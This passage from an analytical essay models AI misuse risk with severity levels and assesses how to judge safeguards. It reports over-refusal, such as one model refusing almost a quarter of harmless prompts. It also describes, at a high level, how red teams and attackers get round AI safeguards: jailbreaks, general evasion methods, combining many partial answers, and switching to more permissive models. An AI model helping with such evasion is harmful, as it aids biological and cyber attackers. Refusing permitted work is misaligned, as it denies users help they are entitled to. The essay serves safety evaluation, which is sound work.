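This represents partial uplift well, because any time saved moves the curve. The treatment of harm is much coarser. An attempt either succeeds or fails, and D is the same whether the attacker spent two weeks or a year, and whether or not they used AI. Advice that made an attack twice as deadly without saving any time would add nothing to the estimate. The number of attempts is also fixed, whereas Righetti assumed that more people would try if AI made success more likely.

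The printed equation for the risk without AI mistakenly uses the success curve for AI without safeguards, although the definitions call for the curve with no AI. In the example, this would give an uplift of 1,200 − 2,060 = −860 deaths a year instead of 500. Safeguards in this model can only add to the time an attacker needs, so the uplift could never be above zero and every AI system would pass.

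An analyst could grade the outcome by using a separate success curve for each severity level:

R = a × Σ [h(k) − h(k − 1)] × ∫ P(S ≥ k | t) f(t) dt, summed over k = 1, 2, …, m

AI could then help attackers reach a mild level sooner without helping them reach a severe one, but the analyst would have to estimate *m* curves instead of one. Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They let the analyst change D to represent better preparation by society, such as stronger infrastructure, but not to represent help from AI.

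### Cyber attacks that succeed or fail

SaferAI's nine cyber models, published in December 2025, let AI affect damage as well as probability. Murray and colleagues assume that each step of an attack either succeeds or fails, and that the attack succeeds only if every step does. They call this a "first-order approximation" because it ignores degrees of success, such as when an attacker steals only part of the data they need.

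A partly successful step can affect later steps. For instance, an intruder may get into a network but leave identifying traces, which make it harder to avoid detection or to raise the victim's recovery costs. The models can't represent this because each step's chance of success depends only on whether the previous step succeeded.

The rule also counts failed attacks as doing no damage. In the ransomware models, criminals steal a company's data and also encrypt it so the company can't use it. If the rule is taken literally, a gang that stole the data but failed to encrypt it would have caused no harm, even though it could still demand money. This case is realistic, since Murray and colleagues note that the Clop gang, once well known for both stealing and encrypting data, increasingly relies on theft alone.

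Damage per successful attack is a separate factor with its own range of uncertainty, and the experts re-estimate it for each level of AI capability. None of the four main factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) accounted for most of the uplift across the nine models. A factor that was crucial in one model was often insignificant in another, so holding damage constant would have distorted some of the results. Each model still uses one damage estimate for all successful attacks at a given capability level, however they unfolded.

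#### Where human and simulated experts disagreed

Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. A language model playing five experts estimated it in all nine models. In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

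These differences compound when the model multiplies several quantities. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts' results may be systematically too low.

The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as they considered more capable AI. Severity is one of these quantities, so it is in the least reliable part of the model. In eight of the nine models, the estimates of how AI changes severity come from simulated experts.

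If the experts estimated the probability of each severity level instead of dollar damage, they would probably agree more closely, but partly because a probability can't exceed 1, as Murray and colleagues point out. Some of the disagreement would shift to the average harm at the top level.

### A survey with one threshold

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a single event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. It did not model the steps that lead to that event.

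| Assumption | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies protect their models against jailbreaking and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The two mitigations together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about nine-tenths. This is encouraging, but the figure is a forecast rather than a test result.

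Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts may therefore have been right about the consequences of the capability but badly misjudged the risk, because they thought the capability was years away.

Some forecasters later saw the results of the Active Site trial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most of them slightly lowered their forecasts for 2028, and their answers moved closer together. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Like Righetti, they expect that much of the gain in laboratory skill would not translate into epidemic risk.

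#### What the threshold hides

The survey treats an epidemic that kills 200,000 people the same as one that kills 200 million. A 1.5% annual probability would mean 3,000 expected deaths a year if the average death toll above the threshold were 200,000, and 150,000 if it were 10 million.

The effect of the mitigations is uncertain for the same reason. They might stop mainly novices, leaving more skilled attackers who cause worse epidemics. If the average toll rose from 1 million to 3 million, expected deaths would fall only from 12,500 a year (1.25% of 1 million) to 12,000 (0.4% of 3 million), even though the probability fell by about two-thirds. Expected deaths could instead fall by more than the probability if screening made the deadliest viruses especially hard to obtain.

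The threshold also makes the survey difficult to compare with Righetti's model, which counts epidemics from 10,000 deaths upward, but only if lone wolves cause them. Converting a 0.3% chance of more than 100,000 deaths to his threshold requires an assumption about how epidemic sizes are distributed. If 95% of epidemics above 10,000 deaths also exceed 100,000, as his range suggests, the chance becomes 0.32%. With the heavy tail that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for large historical epidemics, only 24% would exceed 100,000, and the chance becomes 1.25%. A second survey question, for example about epidemics that kill more than 10 million people, would have given much more information about the severity the experts had in mind.

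### Newer frameworks

More recent work also puts severity in a separate term. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's method to cyber and biological misuse and recommends basing safety thresholds on expected harm. The estimate depends on what a model can do and how its developer releases it. For cyber attacks, the framework also uses public incident data and tests in simulated networks, which should make it less dependent on expert opinion. Its output is still an expected-harm figure, which has the usual drawbacks of an average.

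*R-BED* (2026), a general framework for evaluating AI systems, defines the loss from a failure as

L = S × 1{F} × 1{H}

where 1{F} is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, 1{H} is 1 if the failure leads to harm despite the controls in place, and S is the size of the harm. The expected loss is the probability of failure, times the probability that a failure causes harm, times the average severity of that harm. Severity can take any value, in units such as dollars, hours of outage or people affected, so this part is graded more finely than any set of levels. Each category of harm also keeps its own unit, and *R-BED* does not claim that every harm has a price.

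The formula does not cover most misuse, because a system that helps an attacker may be working as designed. An analyst could replace "failure" with "successful attack", but would then have the same problem SaferAI has with attacks that do harm without fully succeeding.

### The cost of adding levels

Modellers can reasonably defend coarse models because every extra state needs more estimates, and experts have little time and data. The ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range, a level of confidence and an explanation. The experts then discussed their answers and did a second round.

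The process takes weeks or months. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. To reduce the work, they asked the experts only about steps that had less than an 85% chance of success without AI.

When steps depend on each other, the number of probabilities the analyst needs grows quickly. Suppose an attack has seven steps and ends at the first failure. If each step can only succeed or fail, the analyst needs seven probabilities. The table shows how many are needed if a step can also partly succeed.

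| Possible results of each step | What the chances depend on | Probabilities needed | For five levels of AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure or success | Earlier steps having succeeded | 7 | 35 |
| Failure, partial success or full success | How well the previous step went | 26 | 130 |
| Failure, partial success or full success | How well every earlier step went | 254 | 1,270 |

No expert could give 1,270 meaningful answers, so the analyst would have to guess most of them or assume that the steps were independent. The model could easily become less reliable while looking more precise. Murray and colleagues decided against full attack trees partly because data on particular networks is sparse and a model with too many parameters may fit quirks in it.

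Righetti's review also shows how uncertainty builds up. The median reviewer's range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of potential attackers, two for the probability of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths.

This argument is convincing against grading every step, but much less convincing against grading only the outcome. With four severity levels above zero, the analyst would replace one damage figure with four average harms and three probabilities of moving from each level to the next. That adds six estimates, or 30 across five levels of AI capability. If the analyst sets the average harms in advance, the experts need to estimate only the three probabilities.

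Graded questions can also be put to large numbers of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of AI risks on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level starts above 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the level below it covers up to 1 million deaths or between $100 million and $10 billion of damage. As worded, the scale has no level for damage between $10 billion and $100 billion, another example of how easily such definitions go wrong. The experts rated broad categories of risk, which is easier than estimating how AI changes the chance of each severity level for one kind of attack.

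Even a simple model involves a difficult judgement about how AI affects severity. By keeping D constant, Clymer and colleagues assume that AI has no effect on the damage from a successful attack. An expert might be confident that there is some effect while being very unsure how large it is.

### When a graded damage term is enough

An analyst can estimate expected harm by treating each attack as either a success or a failure and giving the successes a range of damage, if two conditions hold. The first is that failed attacks do little damage. The second is that the analyst adjusts the range whenever AI or a safeguard changes how severe successful attacks are, as Righetti did for the deadlier virus.

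Epidemics fit this approach fairly well, because a virus that doesn't spread kills far fewer people than one that does. Simple payment fraud fits too, since the criminals either get the money or don't, and the main question is how much. Ransomware and sabotage fit badly, because a half-finished attack can do much of the damage. For these, the analyst needs at least one level between failure and full success.

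A damage range can sometimes also give exceedance probabilities. If Righetti's range describes how epidemics differ, 5% of those in his first AI scenario kill more than 10 million people, and the annual chance of such an epidemic is 1.05% × 0.05, or about 0.05%. With the deadlier virus, about 29% of epidemics would be that large, and the chance would be 1.3% × 0.29, or about 0.38%. That is about seven times the chance in the first scenario, although the chance of any epidemic rises by about a quarter.

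This works only if the range describes individual outcomes. Righetti refers to D both as the potential deaths from an epidemic and as the expected deaths, so his range may instead express uncertainty about the average. SaferAI's damage ranges do express uncertainty about the average, so they can't show how often the worst attacks will happen. Before using a damage term to check a limit on P(S ≥ k), an analyst therefore has to ask the experts how much damage varies between attacks and how sure they are of the average.

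## When a safeguard counts as a success

When the top event is binary, a safeguard works if it makes that event less likely. With several severity levels, a safeguard can make severe harm less likely and mild harm more likely. People can then agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the safeguard worked.

### Four tests of success

Let P be a probability without the safeguard and P′ the same probability with it. The table gives four reasonable tests.

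| Test | The safeguard passes if |
|---|---|
| Chosen level | P′(S ≥ k) is below P(S ≥ k) for one level k, picked in advance |
| Dominance | P′(S ≥ k) is no higher than P(S ≥ k) at any level, and lower at one or more |
| Expected harm | expected harm is lower with the safeguard than without it |
| Limits | P′(S ≥ k) ≤ Lₖ at every level |

The chosen-level test suits someone who cares about a single outcome, such as a regulator with one legal threshold. Economists call the condition in the dominance test first-order stochastic dominance. Applying it requires ranking the levels from least to most bad, but not saying how bad each one is. The limits test is the only one that doesn't compare the situations with and without the safeguard, so a model already well below every limit could pass with a useless safeguard, or even one that made things slightly worse.

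A safeguard that passes the dominance test also passes the expected-harm test, as long as each level costs more than the one below. The proof uses the second formula for expected harm, which multiplies each exceedance probability by the extra loss at that level. The reduction in expected harm is

Σ [h(k) − h(k − 1)] × [P(S ≥ k) − P′(S ≥ k)], summed over k = 1, 2, …, m

The first bracket is always positive because losses rise with severity. The second is never negative and is positive for at least one level. The sum is therefore positive, so the safeguard lowers expected harm.

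A safeguard that makes harm more likely to reach some level fails the dominance test, but it can still lower expected harm. However, the same safeguard would always raise expected harm under some other set of losses that increase with the level, such as one where nearly all the loss begins at the level that became more likely. So people who agree only on the order of the levels can be sure that a safeguard reduces expected harm only if it passes the test.

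### Three safeguards for the extortion example

Without a safeguard, the company in the extortion example expects to lose $13.27 million per attempt. Suppose it has three options that cost the same. Stronger logins would halve the chance of access. Better backups would halve the chance that recovery fails. A budget shift from login security to recovery would raise the chance of access from 0.10 to 0.15 but cut the chance of failed recovery from 0.20 to 0.05. The chance of spread, given access, stays at 0.30.

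| | No safeguard | Stronger logins | Better backups | Budget shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(S ≥ 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| P(S ≥ 2) | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| P(S ≥ 3) | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.00225 |
| Expected loss per attempt | $13.27 million | $6.64 million | $7.42 million | $6.74 million |

The next table shows which tests each option passes. It includes two invented sets of limits, one stricter about mild harm and the other stricter about the worst harm.

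| Test | Stronger logins | Better backups | Budget shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen level: 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Chosen level: 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dominance | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Expected harm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Limits of 0.12, 0.04 and 0.004 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Limits of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.0025 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Stronger logins are at least as good as better backups at every level, so the company should prefer them whatever its losses are. The budget shift is harder to judge because it makes break-ins 50% more common but the worst outcome about 60% rarer. It lowers expected loss only because a level 3 attack costs an average of $2 billion. If that average were below about $259 million, the budget shift would increase expected loss.

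The choice between stronger logins and the budget shift is even more sensitive. Stronger logins have the lower expected loss, $6.64 million compared with $6.74 million, but the order reverses if a level 3 attack costs more than $2.14 billion on average, only 7% above the assumed figure. Nobody knows that average so precisely. The company would do better to decide how much it minds frequent small break-ins than to rely on such a small difference in expected loss.

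### How binary top events misjudge them

Now suppose the analyst uses a binary top event and a fixed damage figure. That figure is $132.7 million per break-in, the baseline average, if the top event is access, and $2 billion if it is failed recovery.

| Model | Stronger logins | Better backups | Budget shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top event is access | $6.64 million | $13.27 million | $19.91 million |
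| Top event is failed recovery | $6.00 million | $6.00 million | $4.50 million |
| All three levels | $6.64 million | $7.42 million | $6.74 million |

Neither model ranks the three options correctly. When the top event is access, better backups look useless and the budget shift appears to increase the loss by half. When the top event is failed recovery, the budget shift looks clearly best, and better backups and stronger logins look equal because the model leaves out the milder attacks that stronger logins also prevent.

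### Refusal tests with tiers of risk

An AI developer can't observe these probabilities directly. It can test how its model responds to dangerous requests, but has to infer the effect on harm. GovAI's June 2026 report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that developers report results for each major way of using a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

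Most safeguard tests count refusals. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by sorting 542 prompts, written by experts in biology and biosecurity, into three tiers. The top tier has 249 prompts on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the middle tier has 149 on research with both legitimate and harmful uses. Models should refuse prompts in both of these tiers when the user is a member of the general public. The bottom tier has 144 harmless prompts that models should answer, some of them about sensitive subjects.

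Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Depending on the model, between 5.6% and 96.4% of the prompts in the top two tiers were refused. The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98% of them.

The tiers grade the request, but each response gets a binary score. A substantive answer counts as a failure to refuse even if it is incomplete or wrong. The main score also combines the top two tiers. A model that refused all 249 top-tier prompts and none of the middle tier would score 63%. A model that refused all 149 middle-tier prompts but only 100 of the top tier would get the same score, although it would be far more dangerous. Separate scores for each tier would show the difference.

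Failures can also cluster in one topic. In the four most cautious models, a single top-tier topic accounted for 42–45% of the prompts they wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. A 95% refusal rate therefore doesn't mean 95% less harm. Answers on that topic matter little if attackers could easily manage that part of the work anyway, but a great deal if it is their main obstacle.

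Marshall and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on access to information, not a measure of uplift. That bound is reasonable for people who ask directly, but the team didn't test jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), long conversations or languages other than English. A determined attacker could therefore get more information than the score suggests.

The results also went out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, weeks after the first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. A developer could pass a safeguard test before release and fail the same test two months later.

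### Grading the harm in an answer

OpenAI has used graded scores in training as well as in testing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had trained earlier models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made the models' behaviour brittle. OpenAI's o3 fully answered one question about igniting pyrotechnics, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

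For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to give as much help as its safety policy allows, such as a general explanation without the dangerous details. Each answer in training earned a reward of

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A very helpful answer (0.9) that slightly breaks the policy (0.5) gets 0.45, while a safe alternative (1.0) that is only moderately helpful (0.6) gets 0.6. An answer that severely violates the policy gets 0, however helpful it is.

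Yuan and colleagues then used a model to grade unsafe answers on four levels of harm, from negligible to high. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were graded moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

These percentages are shares of unsafe answers only, so they have to be multiplied by how often each model gave an unsafe answer. If o3 gave unsafe answers on 10% of prompts, for example, it would give moderately or highly harmful answers on 4.27% of all prompts. GPT-5 would have to give unsafe answers on 29% of prompts to reach the same rate. GPT-5 actually gave unsafe answers less often than o3, and a smaller share of them were moderately or highly harmful.

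GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement. Yuan and colleagues also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was as safe or safer in most categories, but it failed slightly more often on openly malicious requests for help with crime. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. If so, the new training resembles the budget shift for those requests. It would fail the dominance test, and whether it lowered expected harm would depend on how much worse a severe failure is than a mild one.

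The grades combine how bad the harm could be with how likely it is, so a "high" grade can mean a potentially catastrophic answer or one that is very likely to cause moderate harm. An analyst can't assign an average loss to such a grade, and would need separate scores for severity and likelihood. The grading model could also be wrong, but human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy found a similar improvement. GPT-5 gave half as many answers that they rated clearly unsafe as o3 did.

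### Measuring the time needed to evade safeguards

Clymer and colleagues modeled novice attackers and measured AI's help by the time it saved them. They propose a test to measure how much safeguards reduce that saving. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to harm. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to the requests. Its members should be more skilled than a typical novice and have at least the same resources, including the internet and some money.

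The developer grades what each red-team member obtains on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). When a member's grade for a request is high enough, they move on to another. The developer plots the number of requests each member has fulfilled against the time they have spent evading safeguards, then combines the curves into one.

Banning accounts during the test would leave the red team less time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adding the time it would take to replace it. A separate team measures that time.

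The next step is to convert the result into risk. If an attacker makes Q requests per week without safeguards, r requests take r/Q weeks. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) weeks, then

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) weeks with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q weeks without them

In the earlier example for this model, an attacker had a 4% chance of success after six months with unguarded AI, or after twelve months with no AI. If evading the safeguards takes six months, they cancel out the benefit of AI for that attacker.

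If evasion takes twelve months, the equation implies that the attacker needs eighteen months to reach 4%, which is longer than it would take without AI. This overstates the safeguard's benefit, because a sensible attacker would stop using AI. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. An analyst should instead use the time taken by whichever method is faster, with or without AI, so that safeguards can't appear to make the world safer than it would be without AI.

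How evasion time is spread across requests matters as much as the total. Suppose an attack requires 100 requests. With one safeguard, evasion takes the same amount of time for each request and 15 weeks in total. With another, the attacker spends two weeks finding a general method and can then get any request answered. A two-week red-team test would get 13 requests answered with the first safeguard and none with the second, so it would favour the second even though that safeguard is about to fail completely. This supports Clymer and colleagues' recommendation that red teams continue for months, including after release.

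### Can many harmless answers add up?

If a model gives partial answers instead of refusing completely, an attacker could collect many answers that each deserve a low grade and combine them.

Suppose a task requires 20 details, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of revealing each one. A single answer reveals two details on average, so it would get a grade of about 0.1.

| Answers collected | Average share of details known | Chance of knowing all 20 |
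|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Almost zero |
| 10 | 65% | 0.02% |
| 22 | 90% | 13% |
| 44 | 99% | 82% |

Low-graded answers can add up to serious help, but only if different answers reveal different details. If the model always withholds the same five details, an attacker can never learn more than the other 15 from it. Real answers also contain mistakes, and a novice may not know which of 44 answers to trust. A developer therefore needs to know whether its model consistently withholds the same information, which the average grade doesn't show.

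Adding up the grades doesn't solve the problem, because it can overstate how much the answers help an attacker. Ten answers graded 0.1 would count as one complete answer even if they all revealed the same two details. Ignoring every answer below a cutoff would understate the help, because the 44 answers would count for nothing.

Clymer and colleagues have a better method, which is to let red-team members combine parts of any number of conversations before submitting them for a grade. The grade then measures what an attacker could assemble, at least for one request. The tests by Marshall and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues don't measure this, because they grade each response separately. Attackers' ability to combine answers is also a reason to monitor accounts over time, since someone who needs 44 answers has to make many suspicious requests.

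### A safety case with a limit on expected harm

Clymer and colleagues use their test in a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated limit. Its main claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards does not pose a risk above a threshold T, measured as expected harm, such as deaths per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can't create a risk above the limit except by helping novices along the route that the developer has studied.
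- The tests do not underestimate the risk on that route, and the developer corrects any problem within a month.
- The safeguards stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is in use.

Clymer and colleagues checked the one-month deadline by simulating what would happen if someone published a method that defeated all the safeguards. In their example, risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work. The developer would therefore have time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers acknowledge that the argument is much harder to make for attacks that need only a few requests or can do serious harm within days, as some cyber attacks can.

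The claim needs to specify whether the limit covers all the harm novices do while the assistant is available or only the increase caused by the assistant. It seems to cover the total in some places and the increase in others. In the earlier example, the total was 1,200 deaths a year and the increase was 500, so a limit of 1,000 would be exceeded if it covered the total but met if it covered only the increase.

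Like other single limits on expected harm, the claim also lets a developer offset a greater chance of the worst outcomes by preventing smaller harms. A separate claim for each severity level would rule this out.

### When attackers change their behaviour

All the results for the extortion example were per attempt. Suppose the criminals make 20 attempts a year, then double that after the company halves their chance of access. The expected annual loss is still $265 million (40 × $6.635 million), and the chance of at least one level 3 attack in a year is still 11%. Stronger logins pass three of the four tests per attempt without any need for limits, but in this case they reduce neither annual figure.

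This objection applies to the measurement, not the tests. An analyst could apply the tests to annual probabilities instead, but would then have to forecast how attackers will respond. It is easier to calculate how large a response would cancel the benefit. The number of attempts would have to rise by 100% for stronger logins, 97% for the budget shift and 79% for better backups.

How attackers respond also depends on what they notice. A failed login is obvious at once and takes little effort, so trying again is natural. Attackers don't discover better backups until they are inside the network, and if fewer victims have to pay, extortion becomes less attractive. Better backups could therefore reduce the number of attempts, though the per-attempt calculation doesn't include this reduction.

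The safety case accounts for only some of these changes. Red teams keep looking for new ways to evade the safeguards, including methods that other people have published or sold. But the safety case keeps the number of attempts fixed, even in the simulation where someone publishes a jailbreak. If the assistant's release raised the number of attempts in the earlier example from 10 a year to 15, annual deaths would rise from 1,200 to 1,800, and 1,100 of them would be due to the assistant instead of 500.

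Attackers can also switch to another model. Marshall and colleagues found that the most permissive model in their test answered 95% of 398 dangerous prompts at least some of the time, and that six models together answered all but 10. One developer's safeguards may therefore greatly reduce misuse of its own model but have little effect on total misuse, unless its model is much more capable than the permissive ones.

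### The dispute over bioterrorism risk

Risk analysts had a similar argument after the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected that the assessment did not model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who choose their actions in response to the defence.

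Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in 2010. They considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk but doubted that any single method would be enough. They also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, whether the event is a terrorist attack, an earthquake or an engineering failure.

Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. If terrorists avoid the attacks that defenders rank as most likely, publishing the ranking makes it wrong. Keeping it secret doesn't solve the problem, because terrorists may also learn things about their options that the defender doesn't know.

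In one example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each death toll to 200,000. Since B is more likely to succeed, a conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends protecting heavily against it.

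But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker chooses B. Otherwise, the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is

Heavy protection against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Light protection against both: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but they led to the worse decision because they left out what the attacker could learn.

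Another of their examples shows how past success rates can mislead. The data are invented.

| Attackers | Successful type A attacks | Successful type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Within each group, type B succeeds roughly twice as often as type A. Its overall success rate is low only because ordinary attackers carry out nearly all the type B attacks. Someone who saw only the totals would strengthen the defence against type A. If that pushed elite attackers to type B, more attacks would succeed. A developer could make the same mistake if it knew how often each kind of misuse succeeded but not who was attempting it.

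Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take into account knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

Brown and Cox's examples show that a conventional analysis can recommend the wrong defence even when its probabilities are accurate. They don't show how often this happens, and Ezell's doubt about the alternatives was fair. The case for modelling adaptation is particularly strong for AI misuse, because a user learns immediately whether a model will refuse and can try again within seconds.

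#### Choosing without a forecast

Brown and Cox recommend listing the attacker responses that are consistent with what the defender knows, rather than predicting one, and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. The table applies this to the extortion example. The ranges for the number of attempts are invented, on the assumption that criminals react most to stronger logins and hardly at all to better backups, and that easier access under the budget shift attracts some new attackers.

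| Option | Attempts per year | Expected annual loss with 20 attempts | Expected annual loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger logins | 20 to 40 | $133 million | $265 million |
| Budget shift | 20 to 30 | $135 million | $202 million |
| Better backups | 20 to 24 | $148 million | $178 million |

The ranking reverses if the criminals adapt as much as the company fears, with stronger logins going from best to worst. Better backups have the highest expected loss with 20 attempts, but they depend least on how the criminals respond.

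This method still requires judgement about which responses are possible. If better backups could lead to 28 attempts a year instead of 24, their worst case would be $208 million and the budget shift would be the safer choice. The method also ignores how likely the worst case is, so a company that thinks attempts are very unlikely to double could still reasonably choose stronger logins.
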